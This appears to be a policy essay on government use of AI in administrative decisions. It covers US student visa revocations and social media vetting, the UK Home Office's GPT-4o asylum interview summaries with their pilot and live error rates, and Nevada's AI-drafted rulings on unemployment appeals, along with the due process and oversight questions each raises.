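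Onda's lawyer suspected that officials had relied on AI without checking its output. Watson's testimony suggests a simpler cause, which is that officials matched names against a database, and that needs no language model. Patel's name was on a spreadsheet of 734 students, and an official who received it replied within a day, "Please terminate all in SEVIS." Judge Ana Reyes, who heard Patel's case in Washington, concluded that nobody had checked why each person was in the index.

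ICE's own regulations made the mistake clearer, because a criminal record ends a student's status if a court convicts them of a violent crime that carries a possible sentence of more than a year. Most of these students had no conviction. By late April students had filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges had issued emergency orders in more than 50 of them. On 25 April a government lawyer announced that ICE would reactivate the records and would no longer terminate one solely because of a match in the index. But within days ICE issued a new policy that listed a revoked visa as a ground for termination, and the Department of Homeland Security said it had not reversed a single visa revocation. In May Judge Jeffrey White, in California, barred the government from arresting the affected students or ending their status while a case before him continued.

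ICE never published how many of its matches were wrong. Because it restored the records together, the error rate cannot be calculated from the reversal either.

### What the students received

Most students whose records ICE terminated got no notice from ICE. They heard from their university, if someone in the international office had checked the database. The recorded reason was usually that the student had been "identified in criminal records check and/or has had their VISA revoked", which did not name an offence or make clear which of the two had happened. ICE did not send students the criminal records match or invite a reply. Students could apply for reinstatement, but that takes months, and those with jobs had to stop work at once. Government lawyers argued in court that ending the record did not end the student's legal status, which made it even harder to know what to contest.

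As part of the campaign against protesters, the State Department emailed hundreds of students in late March to tell them that it had revoked their visas and that they should leave. The emails cited the section of the law that allows revocation but not the conduct behind it. The department did not notify Öztürk at all. Wilson had recommended a "silent" revocation, although Armstrong testified that officials commonly tell people and that ICE had asked for her to be told, according to GBH's *Boston federal court case on foreign students free speech rights nears completion* (2025). Four days after the decision, plain-clothes agents arrested her in the street. A judge ordered her release on 9 May.

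As a green card holder, Khalil had a hearing. Agents arrested him on 8 March, and the government filed Rubio's two-page explanation in his case on 9 April. Two days later an immigration judge accepted it. She wrote in a later decision that she "lacks authority to question" the Secretary's judgement on foreign policy. By the hearing, Khalil had notice, a reason and a lawyer, but the judge could not act on the most important part of his reply, his challenge to that judgement.

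He also sued in a federal court, which blocked his removal. In January 2026 an appeals court cancelled those orders, holding that Congress requires people to wait until the immigration courts have finished before raising such arguments. That August, however, Judge Noël Wise ruled in a newspaper's suit that deporting foreign students for their speech is unconstitutional (Spitalniak (2026), in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*).

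### Why rights are weaker abroad

A visa lets a person travel to the border and ask to enter. Permission to stay is separate, so the government can revoke a student's visa while the student is still lawfully in class. This distinction determines how much procedure a person gets.

The Supreme Court has long held that the Due Process Clause protects everyone inside the United States, including people who entered unlawfully. To deport someone, the government must normally state its charges and prove its case at a hearing. In 1950, the Court held that people outside the country seeking entry are due only the procedure Congress provides. Courts reason that admitting foreigners is a matter of sovereignty and foreign relations, and that someone who has not entered has no established life in the country for the government to take away. Courts almost never review a consular officer's refusal of a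 visa. Congress has also barred them from reviewing a visa revocation unless the revocation is the only ground for deporting someone.

When a mistaken report costs a student her visa, her options depend on where she is. If she is in the United States, she can make the government defend the revocation if it tries to deport her. If she is abroad, she may find out when an airline refuses to let her board, and her only real option is to apply for a new visa. A consular officer will then check her social media, as the State Department has required for student visas since 2025, and does not have to give reasons if he refuses her on security grounds.

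The second student's position is the more common one. In August 2025 the department told the Associated Press that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting". By January 2026 it had revoked more than 100,000 visas, including 8,000 held by students, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Many of the people whose visas were revoked were presumably abroad. If a language model does screen visa holders, most of its mistakes could affect people who cannot challenge them in court.

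### Security, discretion and a tool nobody can confirm

The government's argument starts from the danger of missing a threat. Armstrong told the court, "If we get this stuff wrong, you get 9/11." An official told Axios that it would be negligent to ignore public information that AI could help examine. Rubio argued that a visa holder is a guest, and that the country may withdraw an invitation for conduct that would have led it to refuse one. The law does let officials revoke a visa "at any time", and Congress had good reasons for that. A consular officer who learns that a visa holder is planning an attack should not have to write to him first and wait for a reply.

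That reasoning applies to few of the documented cases. Armstrong told Rubio in memos that ICE had found no evidence that Khalil, Chung or Mohsen Mahdawi, another Columbia protester, had given material support to terrorism. A dismissed fishing citation is not urgent either. ICE could have written to all 6,400 people on its list, asked for court papers within two weeks, and still acted at once on the few with serious records.

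Secrecy about the tool makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose software misreads a student's Arabic post, which quotes a Hamas statement to criticise it, and an official revokes her visa. The email she gets cites only a section of the law, so she does not know that the post was the cause and cannot send a translation. If she suspects software, she has only a news article to show a judge. At trial, Hatch declined to describe his analysts' indicators in more detail, and officials claimed privilege over White House discussions. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT's answers came out only after a court order. Even if the student proved the misreading, the department could answer that a consular officer had made the decision and needed no particular reason.

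The uncertainty also affects people whom no software has ever flagged. The unions allege that their members have deleted posts, closed accounts and stayed away from union events because they fear the monitoring. If officials only searched for keywords, those members are censoring themselves out of fear of a system that does not exist, and they have no way to find out. Disclosure laws differ between countries on whether a government must tell people that it uses such a system.

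## Summaries of asylum interviews in the United Kingdom

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has said publicly that it uses a language model on asylum claims, but it does not tell individual claimants. Its Asylum Case Summarisation tool, which went live on 27 April 2026, turns the transcript of an asylum interview into a short summary for the caseworker, the civil servant who decides the claim. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, has been available to all caseworkers since July 2025 and answers their questions about conditions in the countries people have fled. Both run on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* by Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign group that spent six months in 2026 investigating the tools.

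If a caseworker wrongly refuses an asylum claim, the government may send the person back to a country where they face torture. That is a much worse error than protecting someone who does not qualify, and few other agency decisions have errors this unequal.

### Where the tools enter a decision

The transcript of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more. The caseworker then applies a two-stage test that Parliament set in 2022. They first decide whether it is more likely than not that the claimant has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or a political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. They then decide whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the claimant would be persecuted if they went back, and would get no protection. The second stage has a lower standard of proof because nobody can prove future persecution.

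The first stage depends mostly on the interview and the second draws heavily on the Home Office's notes about each country, so there is roughly one tool for each stage. Mistakes by the interview tool are harder to find because the claimant never sees its summary. The country notes are public, so a lawyer who doubts what a refusal letter says about Eritrea can check them.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office piloted both tools before adopting them and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). Neither DOGE nor the State Department published anything comparable. For each pilot, the Home Office picked two available offices. Some caseworkers there used the tool, others worked as usual, and all of them logged their cases.

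| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |

Caseworkers with summaries took 23 minutes (32%) less on average to review a transcript, which implies about 72 minutes per transcript without a summary and 49 with one. The caseworkers logged these times themselves.

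The survey percentages are less reliable than they look because only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase replied. The Home Office left out the second phase because only six people replied. Of the 26, 77% thought the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. If that figure comes from the same survey, it represents six people.

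Some caseworkers said they saved little time because the summary did not show where in the transcript each fact came from. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search 50 pages for its source. The designers had left out references to the transcript to keep the pilot version simple.

The Home Office measured users' confidence in the policy search tool but not how often its answers matched the country notes. Users thought that 82% of the answers had enough information and references, and 79% of those surveyed believed that the tool represented the notes accurately. The missing measure matters because caseworkers who are new to a country are the most likely to use the tool and the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

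### What specialists removed before caseworkers saw it

The evaluation concluded that neither tool had made decisions better or worse. For the summaries, that finding has a serious weakness, because technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker received it and removed the 9% they judged to be inaccurate or missing information. Caseworkers then decided the corresponding claims in the usual way.

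The pilot tested GPT-4o together with human specialists who read every summary and discarded the bad ones. The 23 minutes does not seem to account for the specialists' reading time. This arrangement might be a good one, but the Home Office did not adopt it. In live use, specialists check only a sample, so most of the bad summaries go to the caseworker along with the good ones.

The pilot was also too small to find a modest effect. The Home Office found that a similar share of decisions in each group met its standard, but did not state how many it reviewed. If it reviewed all 334 and all 95, and about 60% of decisions normally meet the standard, chance alone could have shifted the difference between the groups by 11 percentage points in either direction. If 9% of live summaries are bad and one in five of those leads to a bad decision, the share of decisions that meet the standard would fall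 by about two points, which is about 200 people in every 10,000 decisions. To detect that fall reliably, the Home Office would have needed more than 9,000 cases in each group.

The evaluators also asked 11 caseworkers whether the summaries had influenced their decisions, and none thought they had. Experiments on automation bias show that people are poor judges of such influence (see the later section).

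### The checks on live summaries

The figures for live use came out through parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. Illingworth (2026) reports them in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, a post on the newsletter Slow AI, and links to the disclosure. Home Office specialists had checked 203 summaries since the rollout, passing 139 and failing 45 (22% of those checked).

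That leaves 19 summaries that neither passed nor failed. Illingworth writes that any summary that fails "or is flagged" goes to a second review, so the first checker probably flagged these 19 as doubtful. If so, 64 summaries were due for a second review. Specialists had reviewed 56 of them and failed 30. The other eight may still have been waiting.

The failure rate is 22% based on the first check and 15% (30 of 203) based on the second. The second figure would rise to 19% if all eight outstanding summaries also failed. With a sample of this size, the 15% has a margin of error of about five points, so the true rate is probably between 10% and 20%, provided that the specialists picked summaries at random.

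All of these figures are above the pilot's 9%. The tool may be doing worse in live use than in the pilot, as Open Rights Group concluded, but the two sets of checkers applied different tests.

In the pilot, missing information was enough for a specialist to withdraw a summary. It is not enough under the live marking form, so the live test is easier on that point, but the summaries failed more often than in the pilot.

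Critics have also pointed to how few summaries the specialists checked. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* puts the share at about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases between April and July. The 70,000 is a monthly average of cases handled, multiplied by four. It is probably too high as a count of summaries, because the tool started only on 27 April and the whole queue of undecided cases had fallen below 50,000 the previous November. If there were 15,000 summaries, the specialists checked 1.4% of them.

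The share of summaries reviewed hardly affects how well the failure rate can be estimated, since a random sample of 203 would work about as well for 70,000 summaries as for 15,000. But the share matters a great deal for protecting claimants. If 15% of 15,000 summaries were bad, the second review caught 30 of the 2,250 bad ones.

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. Seven is far below any plausible number of bad summaries, so caseworkers must have missed most of the mistakes or, as some surely did, noticed them without reporting them.

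### A summary can be accurate and still leave out the decisive fact

A summary can fail on only two of the marking form's five criteria. One is whether it is useful for getting oriented in a case. The other is "consistency", meaning whether it matches the facts in the transcript, where a score of 2 or below is a fail. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score does not fail the summary.

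In an invented example, a trade unionist describes her arrest in 2023, her release after three days and her journey to Britain. On page 31, when asked about her job, she mentions that police came to her office last spring and asked for her by name. The summary covers the arrest, release and journey but omits the visit. It passes because every sentence is true and it gives a caseworker a fair idea of the case. But the visit is the best evidence that the police are still looking for her, which is what the second stage of the test is about.

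A summary that missed the whole point of a claim would probably be marked not useful, so the form catches the worst omissions. But the form can fail to catch the omission of a single detail, and a single detail often decides an asylum claim.

Omissions are also harder to notice than inventions. If the summary says the woman was arrested twice, a caseworker who remembers only one arrest may go back to check, but nothing in the summary would prompt the caseworker to look for the omitted visit to the office. The woman is best placed to notice the omission, but she never sees the summary.

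*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the Open Rights Group commissioned from outside lawyers, collects research on why models leave things out. Models tend to give too much weight to the beginning and end of a long text, and they struggle with what a speaker implies but doesn't state. Some of this research is on models from 2024 or before. Newer models may well do better, but the one the Home Office uses also dates from 2024 or before.

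### Saving time and reading everything

Alex Norris, then the minister responsible, defended the tool by telling Parliament that decision makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). Ministers also say the tool saves 23 minutes per transcript.

The lawyers found these two claims hard to reconcile. They reasoned that if a caseworker has to read the whole transcript to check the summary, it is hard to see how the summary saves time. They suspected that caseworkers rely on the summaries to a material extent. Illingworth argues more strongly that the 23 minutes saved are minutes of reading the transcript, so the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces that reading.

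Summaries could save caseworkers time even if they still read every page of the transcript, and the evaluation partly supports this explanation. Caseworkers described the summary as a refresher that told them what the claim was about. Someone who knows the outline of a story reads it faster and goes back less often. A caseworker returning to a case after some weeks might also have read the transcript twice before summaries were available, and now reads it once.

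The pilot timed the caseworkers but did not record what they read, so it doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. The Home Office could find out by keeping the audit trail that the opinion recommends, covering each step in the decision. Even a log of how long each transcript stayed open would show whether caseworkers were spending ten minutes on 50-page interviews.

The existing quality checks won't show whether a caseworker read the transcript or relied on the summary. Checkers have to judge from the file whether the caseworker considered all the documents submitted, and a refusal letter written from the summary would still mention the interview, the arrest and the journey. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, adds that caseworkers have no duty to check the summary against the transcript. This doesn't contradict Norris, since caseworkers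 can be required to read everything without being required to compare the two.

Working conditions make caseworkers more likely to rely on summaries as a shortcut to meet their targets. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, found that managers had raised productivity targets in July 2025 although no core office was meeting its quality target. In a survey, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers put quantity before quality. About 42% of caseworkers left in a year, typically after some 11 months in the job.

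The summaries save little money per case. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £25, saving 23 minutes is worth just under £10. The Times has put the cost of an asylum appeal at about £4,000, so one extra appeal would cancel the savings from around 400 summaries. The savings have not shown up in the overall figures either. Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had grown by 29%. Staff losses and changes in the caseload could fully explain both trends, so these figures are not evidence that the tool slows caseworkers down.

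### How good the decisions were without the summaries

Officials did poorly on their own, a baseline Coglianese and Lai would want to know. The Home Office aims for at least 75% of asylum decisions to get one of the top two of its four quality scores. The two lower scores are for decisions with significant errors or errors serious enough to fail. Tuckett's inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions got one of the top two scores in the year to October 2025. The Home Office's own figure was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. As Tuckett notes, the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, concluded in December 2025 that decisions had got worse because the Home Office lowered its recruitment standards to clear the backlog.

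The quality scores measure how well a caseworker handled the case, so a low score doesn't mean the outcome was wrong. In a check that came closer to measuring outcomes, officials looked at 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 had too little evidence behind them. Tuckett described these 37 decisions as likely to be incorrect, though some of the people may be refugees whose files lacked evidence because the interviewer asked too little.

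Interviewers often asked too little, and a summary cannot supply facts that never came up in the interview. Inspectors found cases where caseworkers had told claimants to keep their answers short and had not explored important facts. More than 80% of the caseworkers surveyed thought they had too little time for interviews. The Home Office replied that since November 2024 it has allowed at least two and a half hours.

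This record supports the Home Office's case in one way, because caseworkers who are tired, new and behind on their targets already miss things in 50-page transcripts, and a decent summary might remind them. The lawyers accepted that reducing caseworkers' mental load could improve decisions. The backlog also does harm. At the end of September 2025, 80,841 people were waiting for a first decision.

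But the same record weakens the argument that a human will catch the model's mistakes, because the humans make significant errors in about four cases out of ten. It also weakens the pilot's finding on quality, which relied on scores from Calibre, the Home Office's system for recording quality checks. When senior caseworkers re-examined checks on decisions in the year to October 2025, they found only 38% of them satisfactory, and the share was even lower the year before. Scores this unreliable might not reveal a tool's harm until it had done a fair amount of damage.

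### The legal opinion

The March 2026 legal opinion accepts some uses of AI. If a caseworker uses a summary as an aid and also properly considers the whole transcript, it finds no issue on that point. It also does not conclude that caseworkers are handing over their decisions to software. Its objections concern what happens when a summary is wrong and nobody is in a position to notice.

The lawyers' most direct argument is about fairness. They concluded that claimants have a common law right to know that AI is being used on their claim, to know how it is being used, and to receive the summary of their interview. They thought the present practice was likely to be unlawful. Claimants are already allowed to correct the interview record, and the lawyers argue that they are just as well placed to correct the summary.

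The Home Office has a reasonable argument that fairness does not require it to show claimants these summaries, though it has not put it in quite these terms. Claimants know what they said, can correct the transcript, and get a letter with reasons if the claim fails. A summary is a working note, and nobody has ever had a right to read a caseworker's own notes. Under *Doody*, fairness normally requires giving a person the gist of the case against them, and a neutral summary of their own words is not a case against them.

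I think the comparison with notes holds only if the caseworker has read the transcript.

A caseworker's notes record what they noticed while reading the transcript, whereas reading a summary first affects what they are likely to notice. If the caseworker relies on the summary instead of the transcript, the claimant has corrected a document that was not used to make the decision. The fairness argument therefore depends on whether caseworkers read the full transcript, which the pilot did not establish.

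The second objection is that the Home Office should have found out more about the tools. English law requires officials to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before making a decision, a rule known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1970s case about a local council's schools. The opinion argues that the duty is heavier here because a wrong asylum decision can be so serious. On this view, the Home Office should have measured how often each tool is inaccurate, whether it makes decisions worse, whether it treats some groups worse than others, and whether something simpler would save as much time, and it should continue to measure these things.

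The evidence since March has mostly favoured the lawyers on this point. The live checks do measure the summaries, though imperfectly. But the Home Office has never published an accuracy figure for the policy search tool. Norris told Parliament in April that testing of the tool was continuing, but Anna Turley, who succeeded him as minister, confirmed in August that it had stopped. The evaluation's test for bias found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, and the evaluation reported that the pilot was too small to test the rest.

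The lawyers also argued that a decision may be unlawful if the caseworker overlooked relevant evidence because a summary left it out, or relied on a factual error in the summary. To make either argument in court, a claimant would have to know that a summary existed and what was in it. The opinion also covers data protection law, which is discussed in the section on legal requirements.

It also suggests software that labels the transcript and leaves the reading to the caseworker, for example by noting that paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 describe torture. Labels can also miss a relevant paragraph, but they send the caseworker to the claimant's own words, and wrong labels are easy to spot. Another option is to use AI only to identify clearly strong claims, so that its mistakes would mostly be wrongful grants.

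All this is advice that a campaign group paid for, and a court might see it differently.

### What claimants and the public can find out

The Home Office says it does not tell claimants about the summary because it is an additional aid and does not remove the need to review the full transcript. In a later answer, republished in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, the Home Office said that it does not currently release details of its processes or tools to claimants and that AI had not changed this. Turley confirmed in August that claimants "are not specifically told" about the summary.

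Britain has a public register, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, where departments are supposed to describe the algorithms they use. Neither asylum tool is on it. The Home Office has one entry, for software that sorts visitor visa applications by complexity. As Illingworth points out, other public bodies, including the courts, prosecutors and school inspectors, have registered their summarising tools, so the technology does not prevent registration. The Home Office says that development began before registration became compulsory and that it is completing the records retrospectively.

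A claimant's lawyer first needs to know that there is a summary of the interview to ask for. An entry would provide that information, though it would not show the claimant whether the summary was wrong.

Without an entry, outsiders have had to request information. Two MPs, Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer, submitted eleven written questions. Open Rights Group sent ten freedom of information requests, and the Home Office refused five of them on grounds of cost. The Home Office has also withheld the prompt that tells GPT-4o how to summarise an interview, citing cyber security and the risk of abuse. This concern has some merit, since a claimant who knew the wording might try to phrase answers to suit it. But the claimant is speaking under questioning in an interview, and the lawyers could not see how publishing the prompt would create the risk.

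The Home Office won one of these disputes in June, when the Information Commissioner, who rules on refused information requests, decided that it could withhold further information about the pilots' evaluation from a requester. The ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) accepted that the material concerned the formulation of policy and that people had provided some of it in confidence. The ruling does not address whether the tools are lawful.

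The department carried out equality and data protection assessments before the pilots. In April Norris said the department intended to publish an updated equality assessment once both tools were in use. By October the update had not appeared, according to Illingworth, and Open Rights Group had received only redacted versions of the data protection assessments.

Open Rights Group reported that nobody had independently inspected the tools by 12 October 2026, and that the Home Office planned no outside audit because it considered them still in early deployment. Tuckett's inspectors finished their work in December 2025, four months before the summaries went live. On 27 October, Open Rights Group published a wider study of AI in the immigration system, Chiusi (2026), in *Automated Discrimination*. The study covers the two tools along with others that estimate the ages of asylum seekers and rank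 immigration cases for attention.

Home Office specialists have already scored the relevance of the summaries they checked, so an inspector could start with the department's own figures on how often GPT-4o left out the most important facts.

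## Drafted rulings on unemployment appeals in Nevada

People refused asylum by the Home Office can usually appeal to a judge, who looks at the evidence afresh. In Nevada, the language model is used in the appeal itself. The state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), which pays unemployment benefits, has bought a system from Google that reads the record of an appeal hearing and drafts the ruling. An official called a referee then signs or changes the draft.

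Appeals are the usual way to correct wrong decisions, and they are how an agency learns of its wrongful denials. If the referee misses a model's mistake, the claimant has already used the only remedy most people try.

### From the hearing to the signature

The hearing has changed little. A referee still listens to the claimant and often the former employer, so Nevada keeps what mattered most to the Court in *Goldberg*, a chance to speak to the person who decides.

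The hearing takes place on Zoom, and software transcribes it. The steps that follow are new. The transcript and case documents go to a model on Vertex AI, a Google service for adapting existing models to particular tasks. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* reported in September 2024 that DETR would use retrieval-augmented generation instead of training its own model. With this method, software first searches a database, here of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and gives the model the passages it finds. The model then drafts a ruling that approves, denies or modifies the claim. If the referee agrees, they sign it. If not, they revise it, and DETR investigates why the draft and the referee's ruling differed.

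Using earlier appeals should make rulings more consistent, but it could also preserve referees' old habits. Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at the legal aid group Nevada Legal Services, complained in 2023 that referees were "so pro-employer" when deciding whom to believe. If she was right, a model that works from their rulings will tend to favor employers too. A detail from a similar earlier case might also end up in a new ruling, although *Goldberg* requires the decider to rely only on the evidence at the hearing.

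### A backlog that people mostly cleared

When the pandemic closed Nevada's hotels and casinos, weekly unemployment claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000. Disputes followed, and by the time Christopher Sewell took over DETR in January 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were pending.

Before turning to AI, DETR hired a contractor, Protiviti, for $1 million in March 2023 to hold hearings and draft rulings, which state staff then reviewed. According to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘David versus Goliath situation’* (2023), 16 employees and 13 contractors were working on the backlog of about 26,000 appeals that August. A year later, Sewell told Gizmodo that it was below 5,000. The state had approved the Google contract only the month before, and the tool was not yet in service. Staff and contractors had therefore cleared at least seven-eighths of the backlog without it.

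Under Protiviti's arrangement, the contractor who drafted the ruling had heard the witnesses, but the official who approved it had not. Now the referee hears the witnesses, and Google's system drafts the ruling from only a transcript. This is an advantage over the earlier arrangement, provided that the referee's own view of the hearing still decides the case.

The original contract with Google was worth about $1.38 million, according to Edelman's law journal post *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024). By March 2026 the total price had risen to $2.6 million, of which DETR had spent about $1.1 million.

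### In use, or still in testing

Official accounts of when DETR began using the tool contradict each other. In June 2024, DETR hoped to start that summer, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. The Nevada Independent (2025) later reported in an article on AI bills that DETR had begun using it in 2024. In May 2025, DETR's technology chief, Carl Stanfield, described the tool in the present tense in Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. He said it was part of the reason the backlog had nearly disappeared, and the state estimated that appeals now moved four times faster.

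DETR also entered the project for a 2025 award from the national association of state technology chiefs. In its submission, *Transforming Public Service*, the agency called the early results "nothing short of transformational". It reported that decision times were "reduced by up to 75%", that it consistently exceeded federal timeliness benchmarks, and that consistency improved significantly. It did not give the number of cases or the dates it compared.

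In March 2026, ten months after Stanfield's interview, DETR planned to start using the tool "in the coming weeks", according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. The agency had been testing the tool on old appeals, and disappointing accuracy had delayed the rollout. Sewell said that teaching the system to rule accurately "is taking a lot longer than we thought."

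The 2026 account is probably closer to the truth, since agencies seldom invent delays to their own projects. Stanfield may have been describing a limited trial, or presenting tests as live work. The award figures also look inconsistent. DETR wrote that decisions which had taken "days or even weeks" could now be ready for review in minutes, which would be a cut of more than 99%, not 75%. A 75% cut is the same as "four times faster", so both numbers may come from one estimate.

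The timeliness claim is harder to explain as a description of tests, because drafting rulings on old appeals does not speed up new ones. The federal standard is for a state to decide at least 60% of first appeals within 30 days and 80% within 45. An agency that has cleared its backlog can meet those targets without AI. DETR also attributed the targets to the Department of Justice, although the Department of Labor sets them.

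There is little information about the months since March. Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) reported in September that DETR had begun using the technology for appeals. It's not clear how many rulings the model has drafted, how often referees have changed them, or how many have been reversed on further appeal.

### What 90% accuracy measures

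The contract required the model's decisions to be correct 90% of the time, as judged by state workers. Sewell wanted the actual rate to be somewhat higher.

This measures agreement with DETR's staff. If the staff read the model's draft and then decided whether it was right, they could have accepted a well-written but wrong ruling. If they compared it with the original ruling on an old appeal, the model got credit for repeating any mistake the referee had made. The database also holds earlier appeals, so the software could have looked up the answers unless DETR removed the test cases first.

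The accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish wrongful denials from wrongful payments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 claimants are entitled to benefits. A model that wrongly denies 10 of them, a third of those entitled, and gets every other case right is 90% accurate. A model that wrongly pays 10 of the other 70 and makes no other mistakes is also 90% accurate.

It is also unclear what to compare 90% with. Amy Perez, who oversaw unemployment modernisation at the Department of Labor, told Gizmodo that a tool must do at least as well as a human, and Coglianese and Lai make a similar argument. DETR could measure how consistently humans decide by having two referees separately decide the same old cases. If they agreed 97% of the time, a 90% tool would be plainly worse than a second referee, but if they agreed 85% of the time, it might be better.

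In DETR's tests, the model sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and sometimes did not take in all the documents in an appeal. Sewell says DETR has fixed both faults. Gizmodo's article on the project cited a study in which commercial legal research tools with the same retrieval method gave wrong or misleading answers to 17% to 33% of questions. Those products are now more than two years old, and a current model would very likely do better. The faults in DETR's own tests are more relevant because they occurred on Nevada's cases.

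To the agency's credit, it kept testing for well over a year when the accuracy fell short. It also dropped a separate AI invoice project that had not delivered the promised results.

### How much time a draft saves

DETR says the model needs five minutes to draft a ruling. A spokesperson said human review can add another 10 to 30 minutes, so a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes in total. Without the tool, the time depends on the case.

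| Ruling | Referee alone | Draft plus review | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 10 minutes | 15–35 minutes | 5–25 minutes slower |
| Average, as DETR estimated in 2024 | 3 hours | 15–35 minutes | about 2½ hours faster |
| Several witnesses and many exhibits | up to a day | 15–35 minutes | most of a day faster |

A referee can do other work while the model writes, so perhaps only the time spent on review should count. Even then, the tool saves no time on the simplest rulings.

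The three-hour average may also be too high. In 2023 Sewell expected each person working on the backlog to hear and write about 23 cases a week. At three hours a ruling, the writing alone would have taken 69 hours a week. Either referees were falling far behind that target or a typical ruling took much less than three hours, in which case the tool also saves much less time.

Most of the saving comes from long cases, where a 30-minute review can check the smallest share of the record. Stanfield has said that a hearing can last five hours. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the transcript would run to 45,000 words and take three hours to read. Even the transcript of a one-hour hearing would take more than half an hour, not counting the exhibits. In practice, then, the referee reads the draft, looks up the law it cites and relies on memory for the rest. Stanfield thought three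 to five minutes would be enough, because referees had been at the hearing and "know what they're looking for".

A referee who remembers the hearing would notice some errors, such as a draft that had the wrong person resigning. Omissions are harder to catch, as with the asylum summaries, especially after twenty other hearings that week. Missing documents were one of the two faults found in DETR's tests.

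Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the system would save time only if the review was cursory, much as Illingworth argues about the asylum summaries. The objection is weaker here because a model can take over the work of finding the law and typing up a long ruling. If the average ruling does take three hours, a referee could spend an hour checking the draft and still save nearly two. But DETR's figure for the review is 10 to 30 minutes, and its published plans don't give referees more time for harder cases.

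The arrangement also makes signing a draft easier than disagreeing with it, because a referee who revises has to write the changes and DETR then investigates the difference. Bryan Driscoll, a human resources consultant, argued in the Nevada Independent opinion piece *Wrong answers, faster* that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck and knows it. DETR's investigations could still be the best source of information on the model's mistakes, if it published how many it conducted and what it found.

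It would help more if the referee recorded the outcome and whom they believed straight after the hearing, and the model then wrote the ruling from that record. Many appeals depend on whether a worker quit or was fired, and so on whom the referee believes. DETR wrote in its award submission that the tool frees referees to assess witnesses' credibility, but a draft that approves or denies the claim already favors one side, based only on a transcript. Having the referee decide first would keep most of the time saved on typing and legal research.

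### Why a mistaken finding can last

Under Nevada law, a claimant who loses before the referee can appeal to a review board and then to a district court. Carmona told Gizmodo that on questions of fact the court "cannot substitute its own judgment for the judgment of the appeal referee". She and her colleagues fear that if a referee signs a ruling containing an invented fact, a judge may be unable to overturn it.

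An omission is the worst kind of error for the claimant. Judges decide questions of law for themselves, so a ruling that cites the wrong statute is comparatively easy to correct. A wholly invented fact is also open to attack, because a finding normally needs some evidence and the claimant's lawyer can point out that there is none.

Suppose a hotel housekeeper testifies that her manager stopped giving her shifts, and the hotel's witness testifies that she stopped turning up. Text messages from the manager would prove her right, but the model misses them because they are the last exhibit in the file. It drafts a ruling that she left voluntarily, which disqualifies her from benefits. The referee remembers that the testimony conflicted and signs the ruling. A court would probably uphold the finding because the hotel's witness supported it.

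Courts defer to referees largely because referees, unlike judges, hear the witnesses. That reason is weaker if a model first drafted the finding from a transcript, but a judge who sees only the signed ruling can't tell whether that happened. Matthew Dahl, one of the researchers who tested the legal tools, warned that it could be hard to work out afterwards where an error came from. An audit trail like the one Citron proposed would help if it included the first draft, the passages the software retrieved and the referee's changes.

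Few claimants get as far as a judge. One of Carmona's clients fought a disqualification for two and a half years, including 18 months waiting for a district judge, and Carmona estimated that the case took 60 hours of her time. A claimant facing such a long case without a free lawyer would sensibly give up.

### Delay as an injustice

DETR's best argument is that slow appeals also harm people, including those who eventually win. Its award submission described the "considerable hardship" of waiting for benefits, and Sewell told Gizmodo that faster decisions help the claimant. The backlog supports his point. Sarah Spandrio of Henderson learned in October 2020 that the state wanted $20,062 back. She got an appeal date the following April and filed for bankruptcy two months before her case reached the review board that December.

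Opponents of the tool tend to overlook the harm of delay. If 1,000 people are waiting and 300 of them are entitled to benefits, a three-month delay leaves all 300 without money for three months. A tool that cut the wait to one month but caused five more wrongful denials might well be worth having, particularly if those five people could get their rulings corrected. But they mostly can't, for the reasons above, while the other 295 eventually get their back pay.

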